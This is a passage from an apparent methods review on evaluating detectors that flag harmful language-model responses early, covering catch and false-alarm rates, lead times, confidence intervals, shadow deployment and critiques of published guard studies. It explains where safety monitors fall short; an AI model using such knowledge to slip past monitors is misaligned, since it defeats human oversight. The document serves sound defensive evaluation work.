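4. The catch rate and false-positive rate at that one threshold, with counts and intervals. Otherwise the catch rate could come from a loose threshold and the false-positive rate from a strict one.
5. The catch rate at the lead that the intervention needs. The plain catch rate includes alarms that come too late.
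6. The spread of lead times over all harmful runs, including missed ones. The median among caught runs can rise when a detector gets worse.
7. The result for random alarms with the same false-positive rate. Long runs attract alarms by chance.
8. The expected number of alarms and their precision at a stated base rate. A rate that sounds low can still overwhelm the reviewers.

A catch rate can mislead when it is reported without the false-positive rate, as two published comparisons show. Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to judge finished responses, then applied it to partial ones. It caught 98.4% of harmful responses, compared with 97.2% for their own monitor, but it also flagged 36.8% of benign responses, compared with 2.3% for the monitor. In *SentGuard*, an older guard, LlamaGuard3, had the second-best catch rate within two sentences on one benchmark, at 74.8%,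 but it flagged 59.4% of that benchmark's safe responses.

### An invented detector

The next table completes the report for an invented detector that looks for instructions for making weapons. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Behaviour and onset | Usable instructions for making a weapon. The onset is the first token of the first instruction. |
| Unit and benign runs | Complete responses. The test uses 3,000 benign ones from real traffic, each from a different user. |
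| Threshold | The lowest with at most 12 alarms on 2,000 other benign responses (1% budget, 95% confidence) |
| False-positive rate | 18 of 3,000, or 0.6% (0.4% to 0.9%) |
| Catch rate | 150 of 200, or 75% (69% to 80%) |
| Catch rate at lead 20 | 84 of 200, or 42% (35% to 49%) |
| Spread of leads | 84 at least 20 tokens ahead, 26 by 1 to 19 tokens, 40 at the onset or later, 50 missed |
| Random alarms | 0.3% caught at lead 20 |
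| Expected use | In a million responses a day, 1,000 of them harmful: 750 true alarms, 5,994 false ones, precision 11% |

If the median lead among the 150 caught responses is 24 tokens, a summary could accurately claim that the detector "catches 75% of harmful responses, with a median warning of 24 tokens". Only 42% of harmful responses get even 20 tokens of warning, but many readers would conclude from this summary that most get about 24.

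The figure for random alarms assumes that benign responses are 500 tokens long and that harm begins at token 300. It is low because the false-positive rate is low, so almost any detector would exceed it. A harder test is to run the detector on benign answers to the same prompts, as Lenin and colleagues did. If the detector fired on 24 of 200 such answers, or 12%, the prompts alone could explain some of the early alarms, but probably not most of them.

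### Counts and intervals

A test with no false alarms does not establish a false-positive rate of zero. By the formula for the minimum number of calibration runs, a detector that fires on 1% of benign runs still has about a one in 20 chance of raising no alarms on 300 independent ones. A higher rate would make that result even less likely, so 1% is the upper limit at 95% confidence. At a million runs a day, a detector that passed this test could raise up to 10,000 false alarms daily.

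When there are some alarms, the Wilson interval works well even for rates close to 0 or 100%. For an observed rate $\hat p$ in $n$ runs, it runs between

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}},$$

where $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. The intervals in the invented report use this formula. Its false-positive rate of 0.6% looks precise, but the interval allows anything from about 3,800 to 9,500 false alarms a day, so the operator can't yet tell how many reviewers to hire.

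Both calculations assume independent runs. If the 300 benign runs were ten responses to each of 30 prompts, and the detector always gave the same result for every response to a prompt, the test would contain only 30 independent cases and the upper limit would be 9.5% instead of 1%. The usual remedy is to resample or leave out whole prompts when calculating the interval, as De Negri and colleagues do for a plot of how flags build up before a loop.

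In their main results, however, the margins only measure how much the figures vary when the same probe is trained three times. On Apertus, the share of first alarms before the onset is 66%, with a margin of 1.3 percentage points. The test had 116 looping responses, which gives a sampling error of about 9 points either way, and more if several loops came from the same prompt. The 1.3-point margin therefore greatly understates the uncertainty in the result.

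The same problem affects comparisons between guards. StreamGuard flagged 92.6% of the 813 unsafe responses on time, compared with 89.9% for Qwen Team's guard, a gap of about 22 responses. Kavumba and colleagues give a margin of 0.2 points for their figure, again from repeated training. If the guards had been tested on separate samples of this size, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about 0 to 5.4 points. Both guards read the same responses, so the real uncertainty may be smaller, but calculating it requires knowing how many responses each guard flagged on time that the other did not.

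Counts can also reveal problems unrelated to chance. *Pulse waveform morphology encodes haemodynamic signatures of impending stroke* (2026) tested a stroke alert on two sets of hospital records. The alert caught 168 of 174 patients in one set (96.6%) but only 46 of 112 in the other (41.1%). The Wilson intervals, 93% to 98% and 32% to 50%, are far apart. The main reason for the difference is probably that 62 of the 112 patients had fewer than the five windows of signal the alert needs to fire. It caught 92% of the other 50.

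A language-model detector that waits for several flags in a row can't raise an alarm if the answer ends before it reaches that number. Testers should count the runs that are too short to raise an alarm and include them when calculating the catch rate, because short answers can also be harmful.

### Runs that the detector stops

Testers let each run finish because stopping it would hide whether the alarm was right. When a live detector stops responses, its operator sees what happens in the runs the detector missed but never learns which of its early alarms were right.

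On an ordinary day, the invented detector would stop 6,744 responses. Reviewers reading the stopped text could identify cases where harm had already begun, but not the correct early warnings, which matter most here. They would penalise the detector for warning early if they counted every stopped response without visible harm as a false alarm, and reward it for firing at random if they counted them all as harm prevented.

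After an alarm, a chatbot's operator can let the model finish the response out of the user's sight. One continuation shows only one possible outcome, so the operator can generate several to estimate how likely harm was at the moment of the alarm. This doesn't work as well for agents, whose next step may depend on a real website or file. Letting an agent continue would mean letting it act, unless the operator can copy the whole environment.

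The more general remedy is to run the detector silently on real traffic, recording its alarms without acting on them, as in Cunningham and colleagues' shadow deployment. Yang and colleagues recommend this for hospitals because displayed alerts change what staff notice and do, which changes the timing the test is supposed to measure. Silent operation also reveals delays and missing data that stored records can hide.

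An operator can measure false alarms with little reviewing by running a detector silently. Suppose the operator does this with the invented detector on 1% of a day's traffic, or 10,000 responses. It raises about 67 alarms, 60 of them false, and a reviewer can read them all in a little over two hours. Almost all the other responses are benign, so the operator can calculate the false-positive rate without reading them.

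Measuring the catch rate takes much longer. The same 10,000 responses contain only about 10 harmful ones, and the detector misses two or three of these among the more than 9,900 responses it does not flag. Finding them by reading everything would take about 330 hours. The operator can reduce this time by reading a sample that favors high-scoring responses, recording each response's chance of selection, and weighting the results accordingly.

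Silent operation also exposes the public to harm. Collecting 200 harmful responses at this rate takes 20 days, and in that time about 150 responses that the detector would have flagged reach users in full. An operator can keep an older safeguard running, but every response it stops has an unknown outcome too. For severe harm, it is better to measure the catch rate on staged attacks and use silent operation only to measure false alarms.

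### Checking a published result

A missing figure can sometimes be calculated from the ones a paper gives. Li and colleagues do not list a false-positive rate in their main results, but they report that their largest monitor has a recall of 97.72% on benign responses, so its false-positive rate is 2.28%. The test set is a tenth of FineHarm and includes about 1,625 benign responses, so the monitor raised about 37 false alarms, and the 95% interval for the false-positive rate is roughly 1.7% to 3.1%.

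The reported precision of 97.1% is correct for the FineHarm test set, where 44% of responses are harmful. If only 1 in 1,000 responses were harmful, precision would be about 4%. It might be higher on real traffic, because more than a third of the benign responses in FineHarm answer harmful prompts and are probably harder to classify than everyday ones.

Their detector stops a response once it has flagged a set number of tokens. They chose that number for the best F1 on validation data, not to meet a false-alarm budget. Raising it from 1 to 10 increased precision from about 0.84 to 0.98 and lowered the catch rate from about 0.99 to 0.91. An operator who expects few harmful responses would probably choose a higher number than they did.

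Who ran the test also matters. The developer of the original Epic Sepsis Model reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. According to Yang and colleagues, the AUROC was 0.63 in an independent 2021 test on 38,455 hospital stays. Differences between hospitals may explain part of the gap, but an operator's traffic may differ just as much from a developer's test set.

The following table compares eight of the studies discussed so far. It shows the early guard for Lenin and colleagues and the combined detector on AgentDojo at a 5% budget for Gao.

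| Study | Timing measured from | Catch rate | False-positive rate | Benign runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Negri and colleagues | first token of the loop | 99% to 100% | 5.2% to 5.6% | same test set |
| Lenin and colleagues | onset of harm | 59.7% | 45.8% | safe answers to the same prompts |
| Itkin | first hallucinated token | 24% to 40% | 1% of tokens | same dataset |
| Kavumba and colleagues | end of the first unsafe sentence | 95.1% | 4.5% | a different dataset |
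| *SentGuard* | start of the response | 90.5% within two sentences | 7.41% | same benchmarks |
| Li and colleagues | start of the response | 97.2% | 2.3% | same dataset |
| Huang and colleagues | end of the run | 56.1% to 93.0% | nominal 10% | successful runs, same benchmarks |
| Gao | one fixed point before the agent acts | 2.6% | 0.0% | same benchmark |

All eight give some version of both catch rate and false-positive rate, so researchers have largely learned the basic lesson from seizure prediction. Timing is the weak point, because only the researchers in the first two rows measured how far ahead of an annotated onset the alarms came and also gave a false-positive rate per response: De Negri and colleagues for loops, and Lenin and colleagues for harmful content.

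Gao distinguishes three claims that results like these might support. The weakest is that a model's activations contain information about the behaviour. A stronger claim is that a detector using the activations predicts the behaviour better than a good detector that reads only the visible text. The strongest is that the alarms work on new cases, within the budget, at a threshold fixed in advance. An operator needs the strongest claim, but none of Gao's four settings supported it.

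Researchers could make most of these checks easy by publishing one line for each test run that lists its prompt, length, outcome, onset and first alarm. Readers could then calculate the catch rate at whatever lead time they need, compute their own confidence intervals, and apply their own base rate.
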